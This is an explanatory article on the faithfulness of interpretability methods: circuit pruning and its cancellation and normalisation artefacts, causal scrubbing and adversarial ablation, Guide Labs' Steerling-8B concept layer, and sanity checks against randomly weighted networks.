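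Deleting nodes can also create behaviour that the full model doesn't have. For example, a female name might make one node add 3 to the score of "when" and another subtract 3. These effects cancel out in the full model, but without the second node, it will favour "when" after female names. There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 1,000, so there are many such combinations for a search to find.

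Drori did not trace which deletions produced each failure, so cancellation is a likely explanation but not an established one. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) reports similar evidence from GPT-2. Faumi removed 30 per cent of the model's perceptron neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights. This left in place all 26 attention heads of a well-studied circuit that works out which of two names should come next. But heads that had raised the score of the correct name now lowered it, and the model chose correctly only 17.7 per cent of the time. A component's role can evidently depend on components outside its circuit.

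A circuit can give the expected word a higher probability than the full model does. In the model that Korznikov and colleagues trained with only a few active neurons, circuits of 20 neurons gave the expected word an average of 101 per cent of its original probability. They note that this ratio can exceed 100 per cent if the deleted neurons had, on balance, been lowering the word's probability.

### How normalisation makes a circuit look stronger

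Drori found another way for a small circuit to reach a low loss. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size just before it computes its scores for the next word. Deleting most of the nodes makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, and what remains has a larger effect.

For example, suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours "she", for a total of 10, and the stream has size 20. Normalisation divides the total by the size, which gives a signal of 0.5. A circuit with only five of these nodes adds a total of 0.5, but if the size of the stream has fallen to 1, the normalised signal is still 0.5. The circuit seems to explain the whole prediction, although its nodes supplied only a twentieth of the original total.

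To prevent this, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the numbers it divided by, and reused them in the pruned model. In the example, the five nodes would then produce a signal of 0.5/20, or 0.025. As expected, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

However, fixing the normalisation did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In the wider of two sparse models, more circuits handled same-gender prompts correctly after the fix, but in the narrower one they did worse. Drori found this surprising. One possible cause is that the pruning settings came from a single search for each model and task, so a lucky or unlucky choice would have affected all 100 runs. Drori still thinks fixing the normalisation is the right approach, but doesn't think it solves the problem.

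### What the results say about sparse models

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but says little about whether sparse training is worthwhile. Some evidence for sparse training, such as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights, does not depend on pruning.

The two studies also deleted nodes differently. Gao and colleagues set a deleted node to its average activation, while Drori set it to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori writes that, in hindsight, averages might have given more faithful circuits, but these would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". A commenter was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite.

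*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to give an ablated component, since nothing in training makes zero neutral. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method have a large effect on how faithful a circuit appears. In an example from *CircuitKIT* (2026), a circuit for refusing requests recovered 85 per cent of the difference between refusing and complying under one form of ablation, but under a harsher form it pushed the model towards complying.

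Gao and colleagues defend the use of averages by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so the method is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. That is plausible for deletions chosen at random, but the pruning program keeps the deletions that help, so it will tend to find the exceptions.

Other evidence supports their individual circuits. For instance, the bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted the unpruned model's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, a kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed. The finding that sparse models have smaller circuits is more open to doubt, because it depends on pruning for all 20 tasks.

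Drori's suspicion of pruning came partly from earlier studies, in which researchers got good results on image tasks by only deleting parts of a network with random weights. Another commenter compared this to finding a usable screw in a large pile of randomly shaped metal, and argued that a screw's shape can still tell us something about its purpose. The commenter thought the studies were an example of the "lottery ticket hypothesis", which says that a randomly initialised network contains small networks that can learn a task well if trained on their own. Drori replied that the small networks in this hypothesis still need training, unlike the ones in the studies, and the commenter conceded the point.

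Drori also tried to measure faithfulness directly, by checking how many of a model's 20 most important nodes (those whose deletion raised the task loss most) appeared in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but Drori wasn't sure this counted against them. The missing nodes were often active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning, so they may only have kept other activations in their usual range.

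### Swapping activations instead of deleting them

The circuits of Gao and colleagues did not fully pass causal scrubbing, the stricter test, which swaps in activations from other inputs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the method in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022. Calling a node irrelevant to a task usually means that its activation contains no information the task needs, and swapping in its activation from a random input tests exactly that.

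Redwood Research illustrates the method with a network that takes three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C is irrelevant. If this is right, A should do the same job on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. Researchers can therefore run the network on one input with A's activation from the other, and they can take C's activation from any input. The method works backwards from the output, makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, and measures the average loss. If the loss rises, the hypothesis is incomplete or wrong.

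Drori's circuits would probably have trouble with this. If the full model's activation at a node doesn't depend on the first name, replacing it with the activation from another prompt whose first name is female can't supply the missing information.

The method can still accept a false hypothesis, because errors can cancel here too. Suppose the inputs are two random bits, the correct answer is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise, and a poor model outputs the first bit. It is right only when the second bit is 0, which is half the time. To test the false hypothesis that the model uses only the second bit, we keep that bit and take the first from a random input. The model is still right half the time, so the average loss doesn't change and the hypothesis passes. Checking individual inputs would expose the error, since the model was always right on (0, 0) before the swap and is right only half the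 time after it. The method also can't distinguish between two ways of computing the same result inside a part that the hypothesis treats as a single step.

The more common complaint about causal scrubbing is that it is too hard to pass, and Drori suspects that the standard is too strict. A milder version swaps activations only between paired prompts that differ in one respect. Gao and colleagues found that good scores were much easier to get this way, but the circuits were incomplete. For example, their two prompts for tracking a variable's type always use the same variable name, so the test misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Causal scrubbing is still used, and a 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists it as one of two popular ways to check a circuit.

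### Letting an opponent choose the deletions

The researcher who suggested cancellation also proposed a remedy, which is to search for the subset of nodes outside the circuit whose deletion raises the loss the most, instead of deleting all of them at once. If the circuit contains everything important, the loss should stay low whichever of those nodes are deleted.

Parameter decomposition already used a gentler form of this idea. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, and a second network estimates how important each part is for a given input, from 0 to 1. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tested these estimates with random partial deletions, multiplying each part by

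importance + (1 − importance) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 stays as it is, and one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between fully deleted and fully on.

In the three-node example, with A as the circuit, this gives a total of 2 + 5r − 5s, where r and s are the random numbers for B and C. The average is still 2, so the circuit looks fine by that measure, but about 18 per cent of draws give a negative total and the wrong pronoun. An opponent finds the worst case directly by deleting B and leaving C on, which gives a total of −3. In a network with thousands of parts, the worst combinations can be so rare that random draws almost never include them.

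In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added such an opponent and decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In one example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after the prompt "The princess lost". They searched for a circuit twice, once with ordinary deletion and once with both random deletions and an opponent.

| Treatment of parts outside the circuit | Circuit of 6 parts | Circuit of 150 parts |
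|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Randomly and partly deleted | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Chosen by an opponent | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to understand. One path carries the information that "princess" is female, and the other detects from the verb that a pronoun may follow. The circuit also works for "The lady lost". Its six parts are almost the same as the most influential parts of the larger circuit, so the explanation correctly describes part of the mechanism. But it omits parts that stop other pathways from predicting different words, so an opponent that leaves those pathways on can reduce the probability of "her" to almost zero.

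Ordinary deletion can also hide a component's importance in later checks. In another example, the model has to close an angle bracket. In the full model, removing the output of the first relevant attention layer cut the probability of the right symbol from 0.547 to 0.015. In the circuit, with everything else deleted, the same removal left the probability at about 1.

However, a test that gives the opponent complete freedom is too strict. Suppose 100 parts have nothing to do with a prediction, but superposition makes half of them add 0.1 each to the score and the other half subtract 0.1 each, so they cancel out. An opponent can delete the 50 negative ones and raise the score by 5, which would be enough to overturn many predictions. The circuit would then fail the test even if it contained every part that matters.

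To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate their decomposition with an opponent that must make the same choice for a whole batch of texts, so it can't exploit the noise in any single text. This doesn't help when the circuit is for a single prompt, so some of the 150 parts may be in the princess circuit only because the opponent could have used them as noise.

The result also depends on how long the opponent searches. The decomposed model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 40.2 after 320, on a standard measure of divergence where 0 means identical. The researchers say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much resistance to such an opponent a faithful explanation needs. They suggest considering the deletions someone would realistically make while studying or editing the model.

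Drori wants researchers to settle on a good measure of faithfulness, build it into the pruning program, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) made a related comparison for image models pruned of most of their weights after training. With normalisation held fixed, the circuits of four pruned models were slightly larger than those of the original, by 0.57 to 0.84 per cent of all nodes. When the researchers replaced deleted activations with ones from other images instead of averages, a model with 70 per cent of its weights removed still had larger circuits, but one with 90 per cent removed showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues' models differed in that they were trained with a limit on their connections from the start and kept a far smaller share of their weights.

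## Steerling-8B: a language model with a concept layer before its output

A search for circuits can find a circuit that the network doesn't use. Guide Labs, a company that trains language models to be readable, avoids the search by deciding before training where the readable part will be. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has 8 billion parameters and a layer of concepts between the transformer and the output. The layer resembles the concept bottleneck in the bird classifier, but it has about 135,000 concepts instead of 112, and only a quarter of its concepts were named in advance.

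In its 2026 announcement, *Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs calls the model the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts a person can understand, and to its training data. The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in August and makes narrower claims. For example, it says the system retrieves training passages similar to the output, which does not show that those passages influenced the output.

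### Five conditions for an explanation

The technical report defines an inherently interpretable model by five conditions. Suppose the model writes "goal" in a match report, and the explanation credits a concept called "football" with 2 points of that token's score. (Softmax turns the scores of all possible tokens into probabilities.)

| Condition | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output | The model computes "football" on the way to "goal" |
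| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it | Deleting "football" lowers the score by 2, within a stated tolerance |
| Validity | The change is of a kind that the model met in training | The model has practised working without "football" |
| Interpretation | The name accurately describes what the variable encodes | The variable represents football and nothing else |
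| Coverage | The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | "Football" and the other concepts supply, say, 80 per cent of the score |

Guide Labs calls the first three conditions causal faithfulness and the last two semantic faithfulness. A model can meet the causal conditions despite leakage, for instance if the "football" concept also encodes the writer's gender. The definition doesn't specify the tolerance or the required share, so whether a model qualifies depends on the values chosen.

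Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model mainly so that researchers can validly test how words in a prompt affect its output. During training, random tokens are replaced with a blank, and the model learns to fill them in. To write, it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills in the ones it is most confident about first. Models trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent of a blank. Because Steerling-8B was trained with blanks, a researcher can replace a word in the prompt with one and measure how the output changes, without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

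Guide Labs estimates each word's influence by adding up gradients at points along a line from the numbers that represent the blank to those that represent the word. Of these points, the model was trained only on the two ends, although the technical report describes them all as states it was trained on. For example, a mixture of 40 per cent blank and 60 per cent "goal" never occurs as an input in training.

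### Where the names come from

No existing list of concepts was broad enough for a general language model, so Guide Labs built one. A language model from Mistral tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 500 million tags. Guide Labs grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and dropped about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model named the remaining clusters, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts. Nearly all are topics, and a few describe tone, demographic groups or matters related to AI alignment. A smaller network then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text with these concepts.

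To check the names, nine people looked at lists of words that were unusually common in the passages for each of 100 concepts. In 55 per cent of their answers they said the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17 per cent they said the words did not. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the lists without knowing where each name came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

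This is good evidence that most names suit the labelled text, but it isn't evidence about what Steerling-8B learned. Its variable called "football" may represent something else.

### A sum that returns what went in

At each token position the transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state h. An ordinary model passes h straight to its output layer. Steerling-8B first divides it into three parts:

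known part = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … (33,732 named concepts)

unknown part = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … (101,196 concepts without names)

residual = h − known part − unknown part

Each k or u is a number between 0 and 1 that says how active a concept is, and each K or U is the direction that the concept adds. The finished model uses only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones. It then adds the three parts together again and passes the sum to a linear output layer, so that

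score of a token = known part · W + unknown part · W + residual · W,

where W is the token's list of output weights and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The contribution of each concept to each score is therefore exact.

The three parts would add up to exactly h for any set of concepts, because the residual is h minus the other two parts. The technical report notes that the sum equals h "identically". The released software also keeps the residual when the model runs. Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the page for the software package, includes it in the path from h to the output and calls it a "small correction term". Unless someone edits a concept, the output layer receives exactly what it would have received without the concept layer.

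Suppose h gives "goal" a score of 6. The first row below is a sensible division, and the second comes from directions chosen at random.

| | Known | Unknown | Residual | Score | Score with the known part deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible concepts | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Random directions | 40 | −10 | −24 | 6 | −34 |

In both rows, deleting the known part while holding the residual fixed lowers the score by exactly the predicted amount, even though the concepts in the second row are nonsense. If the residual were recalculated after the deletion, the score would stay at 6 in both rows. Nativeness is just as easy to satisfy, since subtracting the concepts and adding them back is enough to put them on the path to the output.

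Fitting a sparse autoencoder to an ordinary model's last hidden state and adding back the error would give the same result, much as Ameisen and colleagues did to make their substitute model match the original. The two conditions that the equations guarantee therefore do not distinguish Steerling-8B from an ordinary model with an explanation added afterward, so any difference has to come from training.

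An earlier version did have a true bottleneck. Two months before the release, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design in which the output layer received only the known and unknown parts, so any information they did not capture was lost.

### What joint training adds

Training minimises the sum of four losses with equal weights: the usual prediction loss, a concept loss, a reconstruction loss and an independence loss.

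The concept loss compares the k values with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where, so the training program computes

probability that the concept occurs = 1 − (1 − k at token 1) × (1 − k at token 2) × …

With k values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.78, so one high value is enough to make the result high. The concept loss also trains the transformer underneath to store the labelled topics in a form that the concept layer can read. Fitting an autoencoder to a finished model doesn't change how the model stores them.

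The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the unknown part and the portion of h that the labelled concepts don't explain. The independence loss penalises any tendency of the known and unknown parts to rise and fall together, so that the same information doesn't appear in both. In the main training run, these two losses update only the unknown part, not the transformer. Three-quarters of the model's concepts therefore come from something very like a sparse autoencoder trained alongside the model.

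The prediction loss alone does little to make the model use the concepts, because every way of dividing h leads to the same prediction as long as the residual is in place. Guide Labs therefore sets some of the residual to zero at random, at a rate of 10 per cent in the main training run and 30 per cent in mid-training, a shorter second run. Information held only in the residual is then sometimes lost, so the model predicts better if the concepts carry it too.

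To limit leakage, Guide Labs also replaces the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones for part of training, as in the independent training of a concept bottleneck. In models with about 1.5 billion parameters, it compared replacing half of the predictions throughout with letting the replacement fade to nothing. A language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept favours match its name. The average was about 3.7 with continued replacement and about 2.6 when it faded out, and the models were equally capable. This is the clearest evidence that joint training has effects that don't follow from the equations. In mid-training, though, Guide Labs let the replacement fade out, because labels aren't available when the model is in use.

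### What a contribution of 0.876 measures

The company's measure of coverage is the concept contribution:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Each term is that part's contribution to a token's score, and the vertical bars mean minus signs are ignored. The average for Steerling-8B was 0.876 after mid-training. Guide Labs had reported "over 84%" in the announcement and took this to mean the model was not just using the residual.

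The formula can give a high value even when the residual matters a great deal. If the known part contributes +5, the unknown part −4.5 and the residual +0.5, the concept contribution is 9.5/10, or 0.95. But the known and unknown parts nearly cancel, so the residual supplies half of the total score of 1.

Even without cancellation, the residual can decide which token the model picks, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

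| | "goal" | "vote" |
|---|---|---|
| All concepts together | 9 | 9 |
| Residual | 1 | −1 |
| Score | 10 | 8 |

If the known and unknown parts are both positive, the concept contribution for "goal" is 0.9. But the model gives "goal" about 7.4 times (e²) the probability of "vote", and that preference comes entirely from the residual. A fairer measure would compare the contributions to the gap between the most likely tokens.

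It is hard to tell from averages whether cancellation is common in Steerling-8B. After the company trained the model to follow instructions, the concept contribution rose from 0.876 to 0.893. The independence loss also rose, from 1.546 to 2.863, which means the known and unknown parts had become more closely related. Both changes would occur if the two parts increasingly cancelled each other, but they could also occur if the parts increasingly pointed the same way.

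The figure also combines named and unnamed concepts. A model could reach 0.876 with the named ones contributing 80 per cent or 5 per cent. Guide Labs' published code includes a notebook that plots the known, unknown and residual shares for each token, so users can see the split on their own texts. However, the headline figures in the announcement and the technical report don't separate the known and unknown shares.

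The split matters because researchers assign meanings to the unnamed concepts afterwards. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, they identify each one by looking at which tokens its direction favours most. This is the kind of post-hoc explanation the company set out to replace. The explanation may well be right in many cases, and the list of favoured tokens is itself accurate because the output layer is linear. But a description based on the top of that list can miss the concept's effect on thousands of other tokens.

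### Taking the residual away

A more direct test of coverage is to delete the residual and see what the model can still do. Guide Labs reports in its announcement that deleting it had "only a small effect" on several standard benchmarks, and concludes that most of the information needed for predictions passes through the concepts. This is better evidence than the 0.876 figure, because contributions that cancel out can't distort the result of a deletion.

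This test is still limited, because many benchmarks only require the model to rank a few possible answers, which it can do correctly even if its probabilities are much worse. The increase in prediction loss on ordinary text would be more informative, as it was for sparse autoencoders. Deleting the residual also leaves all 101,196 unnamed concepts in place, so the test doesn't measure how well the model would perform with only the named ones.

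The company got a less encouraging result when it trained two smaller models of about 1.5 billion parameters each, one with a residual and one without. The model without a residual had a clearly higher prediction loss throughout. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings, it levelled off at about 31 per cent correct, compared with 36 per cent for the model with a residual. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so removing the residual lost nearly half of the improvement over guessing. The concept contribution of the model without a residual was 1.0, because only the concepts could contribute.

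The two results can both be true. The large model had most of its residual available during training and could use it for whatever didn't fit the concepts, while the small one never had that option. Perhaps the residual matters mostly during training, or the benchmarks in the announcement were too easy to show the damage. Guide Labs kept the residual because it did not know how the loss of capability would grow with scale. That was reasonable, but it meant giving up a real bottleneck for capability.

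### Whether the model's concepts match their names

The technical report tracks four metrics through training: concept contribution, the concept loss and the independence loss (both measured on new text), and the rating of how well a concept's favoured tokens match its name.

| Metric | Better if | Main training | Mid-training | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
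| Independence loss | lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between tokens and name (1 to 5) | higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is about what a model would get by ignoring the text and giving every concept the same low probability. The loss is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. The labelling network assigned about eight concepts per passage in its test set. Giving every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would produce a loss of about 0.0022, which equals Steerling-8B's loss when rounded to three decimal places.

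More usefully, the announcement reports that 96.2 per cent of the time, the model gives a concept a higher k in a case where it is present than in one where it is absent. This is far better than guessing, but a passage has so many absent concepts that, if the same rate holds within it, about 1,300 wrong concepts would on average rank above a correct one. "Correct" here means that the labelling network chose the concept, and a language model rated those choices at an average relevance of only 2.94 out of 5.

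The match between tokens and concept names averaged 3.77, which is between "partially represent the concept" and "mostly represent" it in the judge's instructions. This rating covers a concept's effect on the output but doesn't test what activates the concept. A concept named "football" could favour words such as "goal" and "striker" and still be activated by text about tennis.

None of the four metrics measures leakage directly. The independence loss comes closest, but it only measures how linearly related the known and unknown parts are. It also depends on the size of the numbers, so halving every number in both parts would divide the loss by 16 without separating their meanings.

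A concept's direction can have effects that nobody would guess from the concept's name. When Guide Labs suppressed "academic and commercial publishing" by subtracting its direction from the output scores, words about publishing became less likely, as intended. But unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the direction had been lowering their scores. The company now subtracts only the positive contributions. This makes suppression work better, but the concept's original contribution still included the effect on "breakpoints".

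### The capability cost

The concept layer makes up about 4 per cent of the model's parameters. It consists of two tables of 4,096 × 33,732 numbers for the named concepts, about 276 million numbers in total, and a compressed version of the unnamed ones. The number of concepts stays fixed as the transformer grows, so Guide Labs expects the layer's share to fall below 1 per cent in the largest models.

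To measure how a concept layer affects prediction loss, Guide Labs trained diffusion models and next-token predictors with 10 million to 5 billion transformer parameters, each kind with and without the layer. The company concludes that the layer shifts the relation between compute and loss by a small, fixed amount. Ismail and colleagues had earlier called this a "fixed tax".

The fitted curves are hard to compare directly because the concept layer has about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models. Those models perform unusually badly for their compute, which makes the improvement with size unusually steep. At 8 billion parameters, the best curve predicted a loss of 2.61 and Steerling-8B reached 2.72. This difference lowers the probability of the correct token by about 10 per cent on a typical prediction. The residual also makes a small drop in performance less surprising, since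 the model loses no performance when its concepts fail.

Guide Labs compares the finished model's benchmark scores with those of other open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025. The averages below are percentages over seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
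| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version scores about 11 per cent below the average of the other six models, and the instruction version scores about 26 per cent below the average of the five models it was compared with. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, so much of the gap may be unrelated to the concept layer. Some of it also comes from mistakes that Guide Labs acknowledges, such as blanking out too much of the text late in training and including too little mathematics and code. The most similar model is LLaDA, a diffusion model of the same size, which scores 10 points higher in one comparison and 21 points higher in the other. Measuring how much of that difference the concept layer causes would require training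 an ordinary diffusion model on Steerling-8B's data.

### The claim that interpretability improves with scale

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the stronger claim that models trained this way become easier to understand as they grow. All four metrics improved with compute in both kinds of model. Larger models did better mainly on the concept and independence losses, while more training text mainly improved the match between tokens and names. In Ismail and colleagues' 2025 experiments, however, concept detection stayed about the same across three model sizes, and only independence improved.

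The technical report lists compute budgets for models with concepts from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31, although it describes the range behind the fitted curves as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets, so it is a demanding test of the curves' predictions. Guide Labs made these predictions in two ways, first from total compute and then from model size and amount of text as separate variables.

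| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and text | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between tokens and name | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Guide Labs presents the independence loss as better than predicted, but this is true only of the prediction from compute alone. The loss was two and a half times what the other method predicted, and that method fits the small models more closely. The match with names fell slightly short of both predictions. For several metrics, the small models' scores showed so little sign of levelling off that the fitted curves approach the best possible score, and the company says these limits should not be read as forecasts.

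The metrics do appear to improve with model size over the range tested. This is a real finding about the concept layer, but it does not establish that the larger models are easier to understand. Larger models would be expected to be better at recognising the topic of a passage. All four metrics also describe only the last step before the output, and none covers the transformer below the concept layer. That transformer holds about a tenth of the parameters in the smallest models, where it has 6 layers, and 96 per cent in Steerling-8B, where it has 32.

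### Steering the model by concept

If a concept's direction affects the output, adding more of it should change what the model writes. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested this with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. A language model rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well written it was, both from 0 to 2. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. In one demonstration, the model continued a prompt about things to know before you start as a guide to installing software, and Nguyen could steer the text to other subjects without changing the prompt.

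That evaluation had no comparison with just asking the model for the topic. The technical report added one for 72 concepts, with each concept's name and description in the prompt. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, so it is low if either rating is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after main training | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
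| Description in the prompt, after main training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but it lowered quality considerably. Even after mid-training, steering's combined score was no better than a prompt had achieved with the earlier, weaker model.

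About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, also failed to become active after main training, however strongly the researchers steered the model toward them. Guide Labs explains that the model had never been steered this way during training, which by Guide Labs' own definition is a failure of validity. Mid-training therefore included short phases that added concept directions and rewarded the model for activating the concept and producing words typical of it. In a direct comparison, these phases raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 and left benchmark scores almost unchanged.

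The results show that many of the directions have roughly the effect their names suggest, but they are weaker evidence that the concept list explains ordinary outputs. To steer, the researchers add the direction to the hidden state in several earlier layers, and the effect then passes through the rest of the transformer, so the exact sum at the output doesn't predict the result. Researchers can also steer ordinary models by adding directions, so successful steering doesn't show that a model has a readable bottleneck.

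### What happens before the concept layer

*Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the model's announcement, describes the design as a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before its output. Its author objects that training the autoencoder to match labelled concepts is "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. The model could then look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

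In its announcement and in the post by Ismail and colleagues, Guide Labs responds to such worries by saying that the output is a linear function of the concepts, so editing a concept directly changes the output. This answers the literal objection, since a named concept does affect the score and anyone can calculate by how much. But the same would be true of the random directions in the earlier table. The objection still applies if "decision" means whatever led the transformer to produce this hidden state rather than another.

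Steerling-8B's technical report describes inherent interpretability as a guarantee for particular questions about the output and adds that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable." The concept layer comes after all 32 transformer layers, when the computation behind the next token is essentially finished. Its labels describe the topic and tone of the surrounding passage. If the model recommends the wrong drug, the labels might correctly include "cardiology", "medication" and a clinical tone, but they would probably be much the same if it had recommended the right one.

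## Tests that tell an interpretable model from an added explanation

Steerling-8B's exact sum would hold for random directions too. Likewise, whenever a readable model scores well, a model with nothing readable in it might have scored just as well. Researchers can check this by repeating the measurement on a network that has learned nothing, on one whose mechanism they built themselves, or on an ordinary network trained on the same data.

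### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this with research on neural networks, where heat maps, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Julius Adebayo, who is listed last on Steerling-8B's technical report, and his colleagues published an early check for this problem in 2018. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and found that some kinds of heat map hardly changed, so those maps could not have shown what the classifiers had learned.

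In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same check on sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then fitted autoencoders to both the trained and the randomised models and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature from the text that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether the feature had responded to the highlighted words in other examples.

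For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models. In a further control, every word received a new random code each time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

The descriptions of features in the randomised models may well have been true. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "bank", and a language model can describe it correctly. The score doesn't show that training contributed to the feature. Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and tended to stay low in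 the randomised ones. However, high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because entropy was also high in the control with random codes.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. In one control, they kept the directions that features add to the reconstruction random and trained only the rest. In another, they kept the patterns of feature activity random, apart from the threshold at which a feature switches on. In a third, they trained the directions but kept each one close to its random starting point. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders with 73,728 features. The rows come from slightly different autoencoders, and the best possible score in each row is 1.

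| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Classifying text from one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The third row is the most damaging. To test whether features match concepts such as a text's sentiment or language, researchers pick the single feature that best separates the examples and use it to classify text. Random directions did as well as learned ones (guessing would score 0.5). With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

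The other near-matches come from the control whose directions stay near their starting point, and calling this control "random" overstates how random it is. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so they can still reach a similarity as high as 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to the starting one (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the features in this control could learn a great deal. Reconstruction and editing were clearly worse when the directions were completely random. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than of sparse autoencoders, and the table supports this narrower conclusion.

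Constrained models need the same control. Random concepts served this purpose for concept layers, and Drori's nonsense task did so for pruned circuits. For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs could train the concept layer on top of a transformer with random weights and measure how well it detects "football". The layer might do quite well, since words such as "goal" and "striker" would probably remain recognisable. Only the trained model's advantage over this control would be evidence about what the transformer had learned. For ablations, Barez and colleagues recommend also removing the same number of randomly chosen components. If deleting a 12-node circuit lowers accuracy by 40 points and deleting 12 random nodes lowers it by 35, the circuit matters only slightly more than a random set of nodes.

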